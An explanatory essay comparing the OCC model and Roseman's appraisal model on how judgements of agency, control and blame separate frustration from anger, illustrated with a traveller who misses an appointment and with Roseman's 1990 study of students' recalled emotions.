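# Frustration and anger in appraisal theories of emotion: the role of agency and blame

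## Appraisals, and the difference between a blocked goal, its cause and blame for it

Appraisal theories of emotion hold that a person's interpretation of an event, rather than the event itself, determines which emotion they feel. This interpretation, called an appraisal, relates the event to the person's goals, standards and situation. It need not be correct, so someone who wrongly believes that a colleague deleted a file can be as angry as someone who is right.

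Comparing frustration and anger is useful for appraisal theories because both often start when a person wants something and does not get it. A cancelled flight or a lost job can leave one person frustrated and another furious. If the event does not determine which emotion follows, the person's interpretation of it must, and the obvious candidates are judgements about what caused the event and whether anyone was at fault. Three theories work this out in detail, and they disagree. They are Ira Roseman's model (1979, revised in 1984), Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth's model (1985), and the OCC model of Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins (1988).

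### What appraisal theorists claim

Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues (2013), in *Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, find the idea of appraisal in Aristotle, Spinoza, Hume and Sartre, and credit its modern form to Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus in the 1960s. They define appraisal as a process that detects and assesses what the environment means for well-being, which includes a person's needs, attachments, values, beliefs and current goals. The process assesses a small number of variables. Most theorists include whether the event matters to the person's goals, whether it helps or hinders them, how certain the situation is, what caused the event, and whether the person can do anything about it. Some add fairness, intention or fit with social norms. The judgement about cause, called the agency appraisal, attributes the event to oneself, someone else or impersonal circumstances.

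If a person's appraisal of an event changes, the emotion should change too. Roseman, Spindel and Jose (1990), in *Appraisals of Emotion-Eliciting Events*, apply this to one person over time as well as to different people. Someone who comes to appraise the end of a relationship differently will feel differently about it, even though the past has not changed. Conversely, very different situations can produce the same emotion if people appraise them alike.

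*Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding of emotion* uses a common illustration in which two drivers are stuck in a traffic jam. One is late and gets angry, while the other is in no hurry and hardly minds. These drivers differ in what they want. Suppose instead that a factory closes and two workers lose the same job, which both of them needed. One attributes the closure to a market collapse, the other to a manager who ran the factory badly. The workers have the same goal and the same loss, and differ only over why it happened. This difference over the cause is the one that matters for telling frustration from anger.

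There is some evidence that appraisals of agency help determine which negative emotion a person feels. According to Moors and colleagues, the general distress of young infants divides into sadness and anger once they can perceive differences in agency. They also cite a comparison by Imada and Ellsworth, in which Japanese people were more likely to blame themselves for bad outcomes and feel shame, and Americans were more likely to blame others and feel anger.

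Most appraisal theorists think appraisal often happens quickly and outside awareness, although critics have sometimes taken it for a slow, conscious calculation. A cyclist, for example, can be angry at a driver before putting into words what the driver did. A person may work out an appraisal on the spot, or a familiar situation may bring back an earlier one.

It is less clear whether appraisals cause emotions or are part of them. Ellsworth (2013), in *Appraisal Theory*, discusses Nico Frijda's point that even an essential ingredient of an emotion is not the same thing as its cause. If thinking "he did this to me" is part of being angry, it is odd to say that the thought produced the anger. Roseman and colleagues point out that several studies asked people what they were thinking while they felt an emotion, and that those thoughts may differ from the ones that set it off. For example, attention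 to something repulsive brings on disgust, but the disgusted person then tries to look away. Most of the supporting evidence also consists of people's own reports. *Human Emotion Experiences Can Be Predicted on Theoretical Grounds* concludes that appraisals seem sufficient to tell the major emotions apart, but it relies on the words people choose for their experiences. Such evidence is better at linking appraisals to emotion words than at showing which comes first. To distinguish frustration from anger, though, it is largely enough to know that each goes with a pattern of appraisal, whether or not the appraisal causes the emotion.

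### Frustration as an event and as a feeling

In psychology, "frustration" can mean either an event or a feeling. The American Psychological Association's dictionary, as quoted in SkillsYouNeed's *Understanding Frustration*, defines it both as the thwarting of actions that would have got a person something they had come to expect and as the person's emotional state when this happens. It is clearer to use "goal blockage" for the event of being kept from something one wants, and "frustration" for the feeling about it. Either can occur without the other. A man whose dinner guests cancel may have wanted to see them but not feel frustrated, and a shopper who misreads a sign and thinks an open shop is shut may feel frustrated even though nothing is stopping them from going in.

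Much older writing uses one word for both. In 1939, John Dollard and four other Yale psychologists proposed the frustration-aggression hypothesis, which at first stated that frustration always leads to aggression. In *The Frustration-Aggression Hypothesis* (1941), Miller, Sears and colleagues withdrew that statement as misleading and wrote that frustration prompts several kinds of response, including aggression. In both versions, frustration is something that happens to a person or animal. Sears's *Non-Aggressive Reactions to Frustration* (1941) explicitly defines it as interference with the final step in a series of acts that lead towards a goal. Breuer and Elson note in *Frustration-Aggression Theory* (2017) that this remains the usual sense in aggression research.

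Other writers of the period disagreed about whether frustration is an event or a feeling. *Individual Differences in Reaction to Failure* (Lowe, 1959) collects their definitions. Symonds defined frustration as an event, the blocking of a need. French called it an emotional state that results from opposing forces, and Sargent held that, psychologically speaking, there is no frustration unless an emotion arises. Lawson and Marx, whose 1958 review of the field Lowe cites, complained about imprecise definitions.

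The confusion goes back to early work on frustration, which, as *The Confrustion Constellation* recounts, came out of the psychology of animal learning and dealt in stimuli and responses. Experimenters could withhold food from a rat and count what it did next, but they could not ask it to describe a feeling. Sears recommended his own terms for much the same reason, as a behavioural basis that experiments could test. The habit carried over to human subjects. In a well-known experiment by Barker, Dembo and Lewin, small children played with attractive toys until the experimenters moved the toys out of reach but left them in view. The children's play became less constructive. Lowe calls the removal of the toys the frustration, yet reports that in the experimenters' own theory frustration was a state of high tension in the child.

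Using "frustration" for both the event and the reaction does little harm if the same blockage produces roughly the same feeling in everybody. Some psychologists doubted that assumption well before the modern appraisal theories. According to Lowe, Lazarus, Deese and Osler argued in 1952 that what is stressful for one person may not be for another, so an experimenter cannot define stress by the situation alone. Appraisal theorists want to explain this variation, which is harder to see when one word covers both the event and the reaction. "Frustration" is still used both ways. Simply Psychology's *Frustration-Aggression Hypothesis* defines it as an event that keeps someone from a goal, then describes it as something people experience when a goal is blocked.

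### Five judgements about responsibility

When people ask who was responsible for a ruined evening, they may be asking who caused it, who controlled it, who has to answer for it, whether anyone broke a standard, or whether those who suffered deserved it. People can use one word for all of these questions because the answers often coincide, but the answers can also differ.

Cause and control are the easiest to tell apart. Ellsworth and Smith (1988), in *From Appraisal to Emotion*, give the example of a driver who parks on a San Francisco hill and forgets to set the brake. The driver caused the car to roll but no longer controls it once it is moving. A person can also take control of a situation that someone else caused.

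Theorists use "control" to mean different things. Moors and colleagues describe a woman whose neighbour keeps her awake. She sees the neighbour as the cause and does not know whether she can change the situation. Control in this example means her ability to change the situation, not who controlled the events. Klaus Scherer's theory, as Roseman and colleagues summarise it, has one check for whether an event is controllable at all and another for how much power the person having the emotion has over it.

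People are answerable for something when they owe others an explanation or a remedy for it. Suppose a father is at work when his daughter breaks a neighbour's window. He did not cause the damage and could not have prevented it, but the neighbour can reasonably expect him to come round, apologise and pay. Lazarus included a related judgement in his account of anger. *Safety Needs Mediate Stressful Events Induced Mental Disorders* summarises his view as saying that people are most likely to become angry when an event runs against their goals and they hold someone else accountable for it. "Accountable" can mean either that the other person is answerable for the event or that they did wrong.

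Blame is the judgement that an agent caused an event by falling short of a standard that applied to them. A team doctor who pulls an injured player out of a final causes the player to miss the match. She controls the decision and will have to explain it to the coach, but she is not to blame, because she kept to the standard that applied to her. Penn State's *Chapter 9: Anger* describes a 1962 experiment by Burnstein and Worchel based on this distinction between cause and blame. A confederate disrupted a group's work on a problem in both conditions, but in one he attributed his interruptions to a hearing defect, and in the other he had no good reason for them, which gave the group more grounds to blame him.

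Legitimacy is the judgement of whether the outcome was fair or deserved. It concerns the person affected, so it can vary independently of the answers to the other four questions. Suppose a card cheat loses his money to a better cheat. The winner caused the loss, controlled the deal, would have to answer to the rest of the table and broke the rules, but many people would still say that the loser got what he deserved. Conversely, if hail flattens a careful farmer's crop, the loss is undeserved but no one is to blame.

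Specialists have tied legitimacy to different standards. Scherer matched the legitimacy that Smith and Ellsworth studied with the standards of a person's social group. Roseman and colleagues later measured legitimacy by the person's own sense of what they deserve, which may conflict with social norms.

People separate these judgements less than the examples suggest they could. Ellsworth and Smith had expected responsibility, control and fairness to appear as distinct dimensions in people's ratings, because "logically they are separate". But in their earlier studies, people merged responsibility and control into a single dimension of agency, and in unpleasant situations they treated unfairness and someone else's agency as nearly the same thing. The term "other-agency", used throughout the research, therefore means the appraisal that someone else caused *or* controlled the event.

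People may still be able to tell the judgements apart. Ellsworth and Smith had doubts about their own method, which was to ask people to recall occasions when they felt a given emotion. The occasions that come to mind may be the ones where the judgements coincide. A remembered quarrel, for example, is likely to feature someone who started it, could have stopped it and had no excuse. In their 1988 study, they therefore asked people to recall a time when, for instance, someone else was in control or something unfair happened to them, and only afterwards asked what they had felt.

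Experiments can also fail to separate these judgements. Macmillan's *Situational Triggers of Aggression* reports a study by Fishman that promised participants two dollars for succeeding at a task. The experimenter then refused to pay some participants, who were told they had failed, and others who had succeeded. Those who had succeeded directed much more verbal aggression at the experimenter. But they could complain both that the experimenter had broken a promise and that they had earned the money, and we cannot tell from the comparison which complaint mattered. The textbook also gives an everyday example, in which a cinema attendant refuses to sell popcorn either because the machine is broken or despite having plenty in plain sight. These two cases differ in the cause of the refusal as well as in the blame for it.

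### One missed appointment, five causes

The theories are easier to compare using a case in which the loss stays the same and only the reason for it varies. In every version, a traveller misses an equally important appointment because the train did not come and there was no other way to get there. In the first four versions, the traveller knows why the train did not come.

1. A tree fell on the line.
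2. The driver overslept.
3. The driver stopped to help an injured passenger.
4. The traveller misread the timetable.
5. Nobody knows why the train did not come.

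## The OCC model: anger as displeasure at an event joined to disapproval of an agent

In the OCC model, the traveller who misses the appointment feels distress in all five versions, but clearly meets the conditions for anger at someone else only when the driver overslept. This is because the model distinguishes emotions by whether a person is reacting to an event, an agent's action or an object (Ortony, Clore and Collins, *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, 2nd ed., 2022; first published 1988). An emotion in this model is a valenced (positive or negative) reaction and is always about something. An agent is usually a person, though people can treat other things as agents.

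According to Ortony and colleagues, people judge events against their goals, which represent how they want the world to be. They judge actions against standards, which are often but not always moral, and objects against tastes. For example, a host might be glad that her guests came (an event), disapprove of one guest for arriving drunk (an action) and dislike the wine he brought (an object). Only events and actions matter for distinguishing frustration from anger.

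Strictly speaking, people judge the consequences of an event rather than the event itself. Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer (2011), in *A formal model of emotion triggers*, give the example of an earthquake, which may kill people and destroy property but also teach seismologists something. Similarly, the missing train is undesirable for the traveller because it makes them miss the appointment.

### Distress, reproach and the link between them

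In the OCC model, distress is being displeased about an undesirable event, and reproach is disapproving of someone else's blameworthy action. Anger combines the two. Steunebrink and colleagues quote its definition as "(disapproving of) someone else's blameworthy action and (being displeased about) the related undesirable event".

They shorten this to "distress" plus "reproach", but point out that the "plus" hides an assumption. The event has to be related to the action, presumably because the action caused it. A small formula can make this explicit. Let *i* be the person who has the emotion, *j* another agent, *a* something that *j* did, and *e* the event:

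**Anger(*i*, *j*) = Distress(*i*, *e*) + Reproach(*i*, *j*, *a*) + Belief(*i*, "*a* led to *e*")**

All three terms on the right must hold for anger to occur. A newspaper reader may disapprove of a stranger who cheated in a chess tournament, but she feels reproach without distress because the result affects none of her goals. When the tree falls on the line, there is only distress.

Anger also requires the belief that the person's action caused the event, a condition that is easier to overlook. Suppose a tree stops a train and makes a traveller miss an appointment. While waiting, the traveller sees a man kick a ticket machine. The traveller is distressed about the appointment and disapproves of the man, but is not angry with him for missing it. In the OCC model, emotions concern particular events and actions rather than a person's overall state, so the two reactions can occur together without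 combining into anger.

Like any appraisal, this belief can be mistaken. In Ortony and colleagues' example, Othello wrongly takes Cassio to be a threat to Desdemona's fidelity. The angry person also judges the agent by their own standards, which need not be moral, so the fault can be slight. A diner can be angry with a waiter for letting the soup go cold without thinking him a bad man.

According to Ortony and colleagues, the strength of distress depends mainly on how undesirable the event is, the strength of reproach mainly on how blameworthy the action is, and the strength of anger on both. If the traveller learns that the driver overslept because he had been drinking, the traveller's anger should therefore grow. The distress about the appointment should stay roughly the same, because the traveller has lost no more than before.

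Several computer scientists who wanted to build artificial characters with emotions have translated the OCC model into formal logic. Adam, Herzig and Longin (2009), in *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions*, describe the compound a little differently from Steunebrink and colleagues. In their summary, an angry person appraises one action both by whether it meets standards and by whether its consequences are desirable. The undesirable event must then be a consequence of the action, whereas the word "related" could cover looser connections.

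Suppose a station clerk knew about the fallen tree and did not bother to announce it. An announcement would not have helped, because the traveller had no other way to get to the appointment. The clerk's silence is blameworthy and related to the traveller's bad morning, but it did not cause the missed appointment. If the link must be causal, the traveller can be angry with the clerk about an hour wasted on the platform, but not about the appointment. Steunebrink and colleagues also read the link as causal, so the two formalisations probably give the same result in this case.

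*Other-Condemning Anger = Blaming Accountable Agents for Unattainable Desires* presents another logic, in which Dastani, Lorini and colleagues model anger as a response to other agents who frustrate goals the angry person has committed to. The OCC definition is broader because it only requires the event to be undesirable. Ortony and colleagues count as goals both what people actively pursue and interests such as wanting one's friends to do well. A woman can therefore be angry with a manager who humiliates her friend, even if she had no plan for the manager to block.

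### Where frustration belongs

Frustration is not one of the emotion types in the OCC model. The subject index of the second edition has entries for boredom, confusion and suspense, but none for frustration. This matters less than it might seem, because Ortony and colleagues insist that their theory is not about emotion words and prefer to describe each type by a phrase, such as "a positive feeling about a desirable event" for joy. To place frustration in the model, we have to ask what the feeling is about.

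If frustration is the feeling about a blocked goal, it is a kind of distress. Adam and colleagues state the OCC criterion that an event is unpleasant if it prevents a person from reaching a goal. Distress is the wider category because it also includes grief at a death, which most people would not call frustration.

Some frustration is also disappointment in the OCC sense. The American Psychological Association's definition of frustration mentions something a person had come to expect, and the OCC model has a separate emotion type, disappointment, for unfulfilled hopes. Steunebrink and colleagues give the example of Bob, who hopes Alice will turn up for their date and is disappointed when she does not. They treat disappointment as a special kind of distress, so a traveller who had been counting on the train could be distressed, disappointed and frustrated about the same loss.

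It is less clear whether an angry person is also frustrated. The diagram in the 1988 book sorts emotions by the focus of a person's attention. Similarly, Adam and colleagues write that people feel distress when they focus only on whether the event is desirable, reproach when they focus only on whether the action meets standards, and anger when they focus on both. The traveller could then be frustrated while thinking about the appointment, reproachful while thinking about the driver, and angry while thinking about how the driver's lateness affected the appointment.

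Steunebrink and colleagues found the original diagram hard to formalise because its categories do not build up from their parts. They redrew it as an inheritance hierarchy, in which each type has all the features of the types above it. In this hierarchy, every case of anger is also a case of distress and of reproach. Ortony and Clore confirmed to them that the new diagram accurately shows the model's logic, and Ortony and colleagues include their own inheritance hierarchy in the second edition.

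In an example from Adam and colleagues, you and a friend apply for the same job. You think your CV is better, but your friend gets the job by exaggerating his part in a project and listing submitted papers as accepted. Adam and colleagues suggest that you might feel disappointed, happy for your friend and reproachful. They do not list anger, although you have lost something you wanted, you disapprove of what your friend did and you believe that is why you didn't get the job, which together make up anger according to the formula.

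Their list may be incomplete. The list also makes sense if someone thinks about the loss and the cheating separately and never connects them. But on the hierarchical reading, someone who does connect them is angry and still distressed, because blame adds to frustration rather than replacing it. A person who stops blaming the friend should therefore still be frustrated about the job.

### Blame as part of what anger is

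The OCC definition connects anger with blame but leaves open whether blaming someone causes anger or is part of being angry. In 1988, Ortony, Clore and Collins called the requirements for each emotion its "eliciting conditions". In the second edition, they reject this way of thinking because it implies that emotions are things waiting for the right conditions to set them off. They now use the term "emergence conditions" and regard emotions as more like thoughts, which people construct, often without realising it.

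The second edition also has 24 emotion types instead of 22, but the extra ones are reactions to objects. It keeps distress, reproach and anger. The 1988 model called the combination of distress and disapproval of one's own action "remorse", which the second edition replaces with "self-anger".

For Ortony and colleagues, emotions emerge from affect rather than being elicited. Affect is any good or bad feeling, whether or not it is about anything, and it becomes an emotion when it acquires specific content. A bad feeling about a missed appointment is distress. If the feeling is also about the driver who should have been at work, it is anger. Blame is therefore part of what makes the feeling anger rather than a trigger for it, just as having three sides is part of what makes a figure a triangle.

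Ortony and colleagues use mild cases to argue for defining emotions this way. A feature that distinguishes one emotion from another should be present whether the emotion is weak or strong. Bodily feelings, facial expressions and behaviour don't meet this requirement. An uncomfortable warm feeling may separate intense anger from intense fear, but it also occurs in embarrassment and is probably absent in mild irritation. According to Ortony and colleagues, the way a person construes the situation is always present, so we can always distinguish blaming someone for harming us from merely envisaging an undesirable event.

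The weak point of this argument is the claim that the construal is always present. Physical signs vary with intensity, but this does not show that every angry person blames someone. People say they are angry about the weather or a bad back. Ortony and colleagues address the absence of a blameable agent in their discussion of the anger type.

Their theory allows at least two replies. They hold that the cognitions in an emotion can be unconscious, so a man who is angry about his back may be blaming someone, perhaps his doctor, without noticing. They also distinguish emotion types from emotion words, so he may be calling distress "anger". Either reply could be right in a particular case. But if a defender can always use one or the other, no report of anger without blame could count against the model.

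A drawback of the OCC model is that it treats "anger requires blame" as a statement of what anger is, so no counterexample could refute the claim, because the model would not classify a case without blame as anger. On a causal theory, the claim is about how anger comes about, and a clear case of anger without blame would refute it. Evidence could still show that the OCC model's anger type is not useful, for instance if people who blame someone for a loss turned out to feel and act just like people who do not.

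The two views also differ about what happens when blame stops. Suppose the traveller is furious with the driver, then learns that the driver had stopped to help an injured passenger. If blame only triggers anger, the anger could continue for a while after the blame stops. If blame is part of anger, the anger must end when the blame does, even if the traveller's heart is still pounding. People sometimes say they are still angry with someone they know was not at fault. A defender of the OCC model would have to say that they still blame the person at some level, or that they now feel distress instead.

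Blame is also not enough for anger. Ortony and colleagues claim only that conceptualising a situation in a certain way creates the potential for a particular type of emotion, and in their model this potential has to exceed a threshold before the emotion occurs. A commuter whose driver oversleeps every week might believe everything in the formula and still not feel angry. The formula is therefore best read as a description of what an angry person's feeling is about, not as a prediction that everyone who has these thoughts will feel angry.

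The OCC model is less vulnerable to one old objection to appraisal theories. Around 1980, the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that feelings often come before cognition. He found that people preferred things they had seen more often, even when they could not remember which ones those were. This is hard to explain if a judgement has to trigger every emotion. In the OCC model, the traveller can feel bad before taking in what has happened, and the feeling can become distress or anger as its content becomes clearer.

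Ortony and colleagues still use some causal language in the second edition, where they write that descriptions of situations can be "sufficient to produce" individual emotions. They also say that their theory covers the structure of emotions and not the processes that generate them, so it does not explain why one traveller blames the driver and another does not. Steunebrink and colleagues, like Adam and colleagues, worked from the first edition and describe the OCC conditions as triggers. Their analyses of anger do not depend on this, since the same three parts can describe either what triggers anger or what it consists of.

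Brosch (2013) notes in *On the Role of Appraisal Processes in the Construction of Emotion* that dividing appraisal models into causal and "noncausal" ones more or less merges the noncausal group, which includes OCC, with theories in which people construct their emotions. He argues against this division by pointing out that many appraisal theorists agree on some central issues. For example, a causal theorist and Ortony could agree that angry people typically blame someone, and disagree only about whether the blame comes before the anger.

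### The missed appointment in OCC terms

The table below applies the definitions to the traveller. It assumes the traveller has ordinary standards, for example that drivers should turn up for work on time and that people should help the injured.

| Why the traveller missed the appointment | Blameworthy action | Emotion in the OCC model |
|---|---|---|
| A tree fell on the line | None | Distress |
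| The driver overslept | The driver's failure to turn up on time | Anger |
| The driver stopped to help an injured passenger | None | Distress, perhaps with admiration |
| The traveller misread the timetable | The traveller's own carelessness | Self-anger (remorse in 1988) |
| Nobody knows why the train did not come | None that the traveller knows of | Distress |

Most of these results could change if the traveller saw the situation differently. If the traveller thinks the railway should have cut the tree down years ago, the first case becomes anger at the railway. Presuming that someone was careless is also enough for anger, even if nobody knows the cause. A traveller who hears that the driver had been up all night with a sick child may no longer blame him, which leaves only distress.

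Whether a person feels anger or self-anger can also depend on whether they see the agent as separate from themselves. Steunebrink and colleagues explain that a mother can be proud of what her son has done because she sees the two of them as a single "cognitive unit". The same should apply to blame. If the traveller's wife had misread the timetable, the traveller could be angry with her as a separate person, or could see the mistake as one they had made together.

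The case of the driver who stops to help best separates cause from blame. He caused the missed appointment as surely as the driver who overslept. He also did so deliberately, in the sense that he chose to stop, whereas nobody chooses to oversleep. Yet the OCC model predicts anger at the driver who overslept and only distress over the one who stopped, because stopping to help was not blameworthy.

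The traveller might even admire the driver while being upset about the appointment, since a person can have several emotions about the same situation, including ones that seem to conflict. The OCC model has no compound type for distress combined with admiration, because its compounds pair bad events with blameworthy actions and good events with praiseworthy ones.

Steunebrink and colleagues add that a person can judge one action both praiseworthy and blameworthy. A traveller might admire the driver's kindness but still think he should have called an ambulance and driven on, and so could be angry with him. The two travellers would agree that the driver caused the delay and meant to stop, and disagree only about what a driver ought to do when a passenger is hurt.

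## Roseman's model: the same blocked goal, sorted by who caused it

In Ira Roseman's model, by contrast, anger depends on who caused the event, so the traveller can be angry with the driver who stopped to help an injured passenger even without thinking he did anything wrong. The model also includes frustration, which is missing from the OCC types, as a separate emotion that differs from anger only in the appraisal of who caused the event.

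### A grid of appraisals

Roseman sets out the model as a grid, with the possible answers for each appraisal along the edges and the emotion each combination leads to in the boxes. According to Roseman and colleagues, the 1979 version has five appraisals. People judge whether a reward or a punishment is at stake, whether it is present or absent, whether the outcome is certain, whether they deserved a good or a bad one, and whether circumstances, someone else or they themselves caused it.

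In 1984, Roseman used the term "motive-inconsistent" for missing a reward and for suffering a punishment, since both go against what a person wants. Examples include a blocked goal and a toothache.

In Roseman's model, frustration and anger differ only in the appraisal of agency. A woman who can't get into her flat is frustrated if the lock has jammed and angry if her flatmate has gone out with both sets of keys. If she left her own keys at work, she feels regret or guilt, depending on the version of the model.

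Some of the other appraisals distinguish emotions close to frustration but make no difference to frustration itself. In the 1984 version, missing a reward can lead to sadness and suffering a punishment can lead to distress, but either can lead to frustration. A man can be frustrated because he can't get a concert ticket or because he can't switch off an alarm. Similarly, uncertainty distinguishes fear from sadness, but people can be frustrated or angry about both certain and uncertain outcomes.

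Neither agency nor legitimacy, the 1979 appraisal of what people deserve, involves a judgement of blame. If the flatmate rushed a neighbour to hospital and forgot that she had both sets of keys, the woman outside still deserves to get into her own home. All the conditions for anger are met, even if she does not blame her flatmate. Roseman's grid therefore does not require fault for anger, though theorists disagree about whether anger can occur without it.

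On the hierarchical reading of the OCC model, anger includes distress, whereas Roseman's grid puts frustration and anger in separate boxes. If the woman learns that the flatmate left her keys under the mat and that the lock had jammed after all, frustration should replace her anger on Roseman's model. In OCC terms, she would lose the reproach and keep the distress.

### Deserving a good outcome, then being strong

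Roseman's model requires more than a blocked goal for either frustration or anger. In the 1979 version, people also had to believe they deserved a positive outcome. If they believed they deserved a negative one, they would feel sorrow, distress or fear when circumstances were the cause, dislike when another person was, and guilt when they were themselves. For example, a runner who has trained for a year is frustrated when fog cancels the race, while one who skipped training and thinks he deserves to miss it feels only sorrow.

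In 1984, Roseman replaced deservingness with power, meaning whether people see themselves as strong or weak in the situation. Those who feel weak are sad, distressed or afraid instead of frustrated, and if someone else caused the event, they dislike that person instead of being angry. People who caused the event themselves feel guilt or shame if they see themselves as weak, and regret if they see themselves as strong.

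The two conditions are related in Roseman's 1984 model, which proposes that being in the right affects emotions only to the extent that it puts a person in a position of strength. For example, a tenant whose landlord keeps her deposit may feel strong because the contract entitles her to the money. If she thought no court would enforce the contract, being in the right would give her no power, and the model would predict dislike.

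In an early test of the grid in 1983, Roseman gave people short stories that varied the appraisals and asked them to rate how strongly the characters would feel various emotions. All five appraisals affected the ratings, but legitimacy and agency matched his predictions less well than the others, which raised doubts about those parts of the grid. The participants were also guessing at the characters' feelings, and might have felt something quite different if the events had happened to them.

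### What 161 students remembered

In their 1990 study, Roseman and colleagues therefore asked 161 students about emotions they had actually felt. The students, 125 of whom were women, were aged 18 to 79, with a median age of 20. The researchers grouped 16 emotions into eight pairs and randomly assigned each student one pair. Each student then recalled one occasion for each emotion in the pair.

The researchers paired frustration with shame, and anger with unfriendliness, the study's name for the dislike in the grid. No student described both a frustrating event and an angering one, so any comparison of the two emotions is between different people. The researchers also analysed the students' first and second memories separately to see whether each result would repeat, which left only about ten memories of each emotion in each analysis.

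The students wrote down what had happened, often in a page or more, and then identified what had directly caused the emotion. This second step was necessary because pilot tests had shown that one story could include several events and emotions. The students then used nine-point scales to rate how intensely they had felt each of the 16 emotions and to answer 44 questions about how they had appraised the event.

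Three of these questions were about agency. The students rated how far they had thought at the time that the event was caused by circumstances beyond anyone's control, by someone else and by themselves. The researchers kept the three ratings separate because people often see more than one cause for the same event.

In both the first and the second memories, students saw other people as the cause of events that made them angry and gave circumstances little weight, as Roseman had predicted. But in both sets they also saw other people, rather than circumstances, as the cause of events that frustrated them. This is awkward for the model, which separates frustration from anger only by agency.

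The agency appraisal predicted other emotions better. Students saw themselves as the cause of events that led to shame and guilt, and gave circumstances a large role in events that made them sad. Across all 16 emotions, the ratings of circumstances, other people and oneself as causes each fitted Roseman's predictions significantly in both sets of memories. Frustration was one of a few exceptions, along with surprise and disgust. Students attributed the events behind all three to other people.

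One student recalled being angry with her boyfriend for ending their relationship because he wanted to see other girls too. Another recalled being sad about a breakup that she and her boyfriend had discussed and agreed on. The different causes fit the grid, but the angry student also felt that her boyfriend had "absolutely no right" to treat her as he did. We can't tell from a memory like hers whether she was angry because he caused the breakup or because she thought he had wronged her.

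The evidence supported the role of agency better than it supported the conditions that frustration and anger were supposed to share. Roseman had predicted that people would feel strong in situations that led to frustration, anger or regret, but they did not feel particularly strong in any of them. Students generally rated their power as relatively high in positive experiences and relatively low in negative ones, so power did little to distinguish one negative emotion from another.

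Students believed that they deserved a positive outcome when they were frustrated, angry or regretful, as the 1979 version predicted. But they believed the same when they felt any of the other emotions, including fear and sadness. The exceptions were guilt and, in the first set of memories only, shame.

The legitimacy result cannot show whether a sense of injustice separates anger from frustration, because the final measure left out the question about injustice. The researchers had written three questions to measure legitimacy, about injustice, deservingness and being morally right or wrong. They dropped the injustice question because its answers correlated poorly with answers to the other two, and dropping it raised the measure's reliability from 0.39 to 0.63. This was a reasonable way to improve the scale, but it removed the question closest to the angry student's complaint about her boyfriend.

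### Attention to the event or to the person

Roseman and colleagues suggested that frustration depends on what a person focuses on. They proposed that it can occur when someone attributes the event to circumstances, does not think about its cause, or knows who caused it but focuses on the event instead. They did not conclude that frustration requires another person as its cause, pointing out that unsolvable tasks frustrate people too.

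Their example is a student who gets a low grade. She may be frustrated because she thinks the material was hard to learn, or because she is thinking only about the grade, not why it was low. She may even believe the teacher caused it and still be frustrated, as long as she focuses on the grade. If she focuses on the teacher as the cause, she will feel something towards him, such as anger.

On this basis, they divided emotions into three groups:

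- **Event-directed emotions** are joy, relief, hope, surprise, distress, disgust, sadness, fear and frustration. The cause of the event is circumstances, or the person has not specified a cause or is disregarding it.
- **Other-directed emotions** are affection, unfriendliness and anger. The person focuses on someone else as the cause.
- **Self-directed emotions** are pride, shame, guilt and regret. The person focuses on themselves as the cause.

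Bernard Weiner had made a similar distinction in 1985 between emotions that depend on the outcome, such as frustration, and emotions that depend on what people think caused it, such as anger.

Under this revision, the agency appraisal that someone else caused the event is no longer enough for anger. The person also has to be attending to that cause. If two students agree that the teacher caused their low grades, both should be angry according to the original grid, but in the revised version one can be angry and the other frustrated.

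The revision explains why students named other people as the cause of frustrating events, but it makes the claim about frustration harder to test. Because frustration is now compatible with any cause, ratings of causes alone could not count against the claim. A researcher would also have to know where the person's attention was, which the 1990 study did not measure. The authors proposed the idea after seeing the results and listed it among the questions for future research.

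Another possible explanation is that the analysis grouped memories by the emotion students had been asked to recall, so a student describing frustration may have rated the cause of an event that had also made her angry. The researchers found this kind of mixture in memories of relief. One woman who was relieved that her mother did not have cancer reported a lot of uncertainty, but her story suggested that the uncertainty came from her earlier fear.

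The choice of memories may have mattered too. The students tended to describe important experiences that were likely to involve other people, such as conflicts with schoolmates or co-workers and the end of friendships. A jammed lock can be very frustrating, but few people would choose it when asked to write about an emotional experience.

The wording of the questions gives some support to part of the authors' explanation. They asked students how much they had thought *at the time* that someone else caused the event. If the students remembered correctly, many of them had a cause in mind while they were frustrated. They would then be like the student who knows that the teacher caused her grade but focuses on the grade, rather than the one who has never thought about the cause.

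### From power to control potential

The failure of the power prediction led to a different change. Roseman and colleagues suspected that their questions had measured whether people could have prevented the event, while anger might depend on whether they can respond to it. Someone whose bicycle has just been stolen may well feel powerless when asked about the theft, since she failed to prevent it, but she may still think she can catch the thief.

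In 1996, Roseman's model used "control potential", the appraisal of whether one can do anything about a negative event. The version in Roseman's *Functions of Anger in the Emotion System* (2018) has seven appraisals and 17 emotions. In this version, a person feels anger when an event has motive-inconsistent effects (such as blocking a goal), another person caused it, and control potential is fairly high. If circumstances caused the event and the other two conditions hold, the person feels frustration.

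The 2018 version also keeps much of the 1990 idea about attention. Its agency appraisal has the value "unspecified or impersonal" where the original had only circumstances. Roseman classes frustration as a response to events in general and describes it as suited to all kinds of interference, including the impersonal kind.

Roseman explains the conditions by what each emotion is useful for, since he regards emotions as general-purpose strategies for coping with different types of situation. Anger puts pressure on someone to act differently, for example by shouting at or criticising them, so it is useful only if a person's behaviour is the problem and pressure might change it. The woman outside her flat might get her flatmate to hurry home by shouting at her over the phone, but shouting would not help her open the lock. Frustration makes people try harder to overcome an obstacle.

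This explanation doesn't quite match the grid. Roseman says that attacking someone would be ineffective if no other person had caused the problem *or could remedy it*. Suppose the lock has jammed and the landlord, who could open the back door, refuses to come. Anger at him might get the woman in, although he didn't cause the jam. The grid can account for this only by treating his refusal as a separate event that he caused.

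Roseman acknowledges that the evidence that anger requires control potential is mixed. In a study by Keltner and colleagues, fraternity members with more power showed more angry expressions than less powerful members when they teased each other. Lemay and colleagues found in two studies of recalled anger that angrier people also saw themselves as having more control, but several other studies have produced conflicting results. Roseman thinks this may be because angry people lacked the control to prevent the event but believe they can do something about it now, so their answers depend on which kind of control researchers ask about.

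Roseman finds further support in cases where control seems to fade over time. A young child separated from a caregiver first protests, sometimes with tantrums, and later despairs. Roseman thinks this happens because the child gradually stops believing that anything can bring the caregiver back. The sequence fits the model, but tiredness could also explain why a child stops protesting.

Roseman's broad definition of control potential makes the condition harder to test. He suggests that when people have no real control, the thought that something should not have happened may still give them a "primitive or temporary" sense of it. This could explain why people get furious about things they can't change. But if objecting to an event counts as a sense of control, it is hard to imagine an angry person who lacks it. However, Roseman doubts that anger always requires a judgement of unfairness, which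 he sees as one of several sources of control potential.

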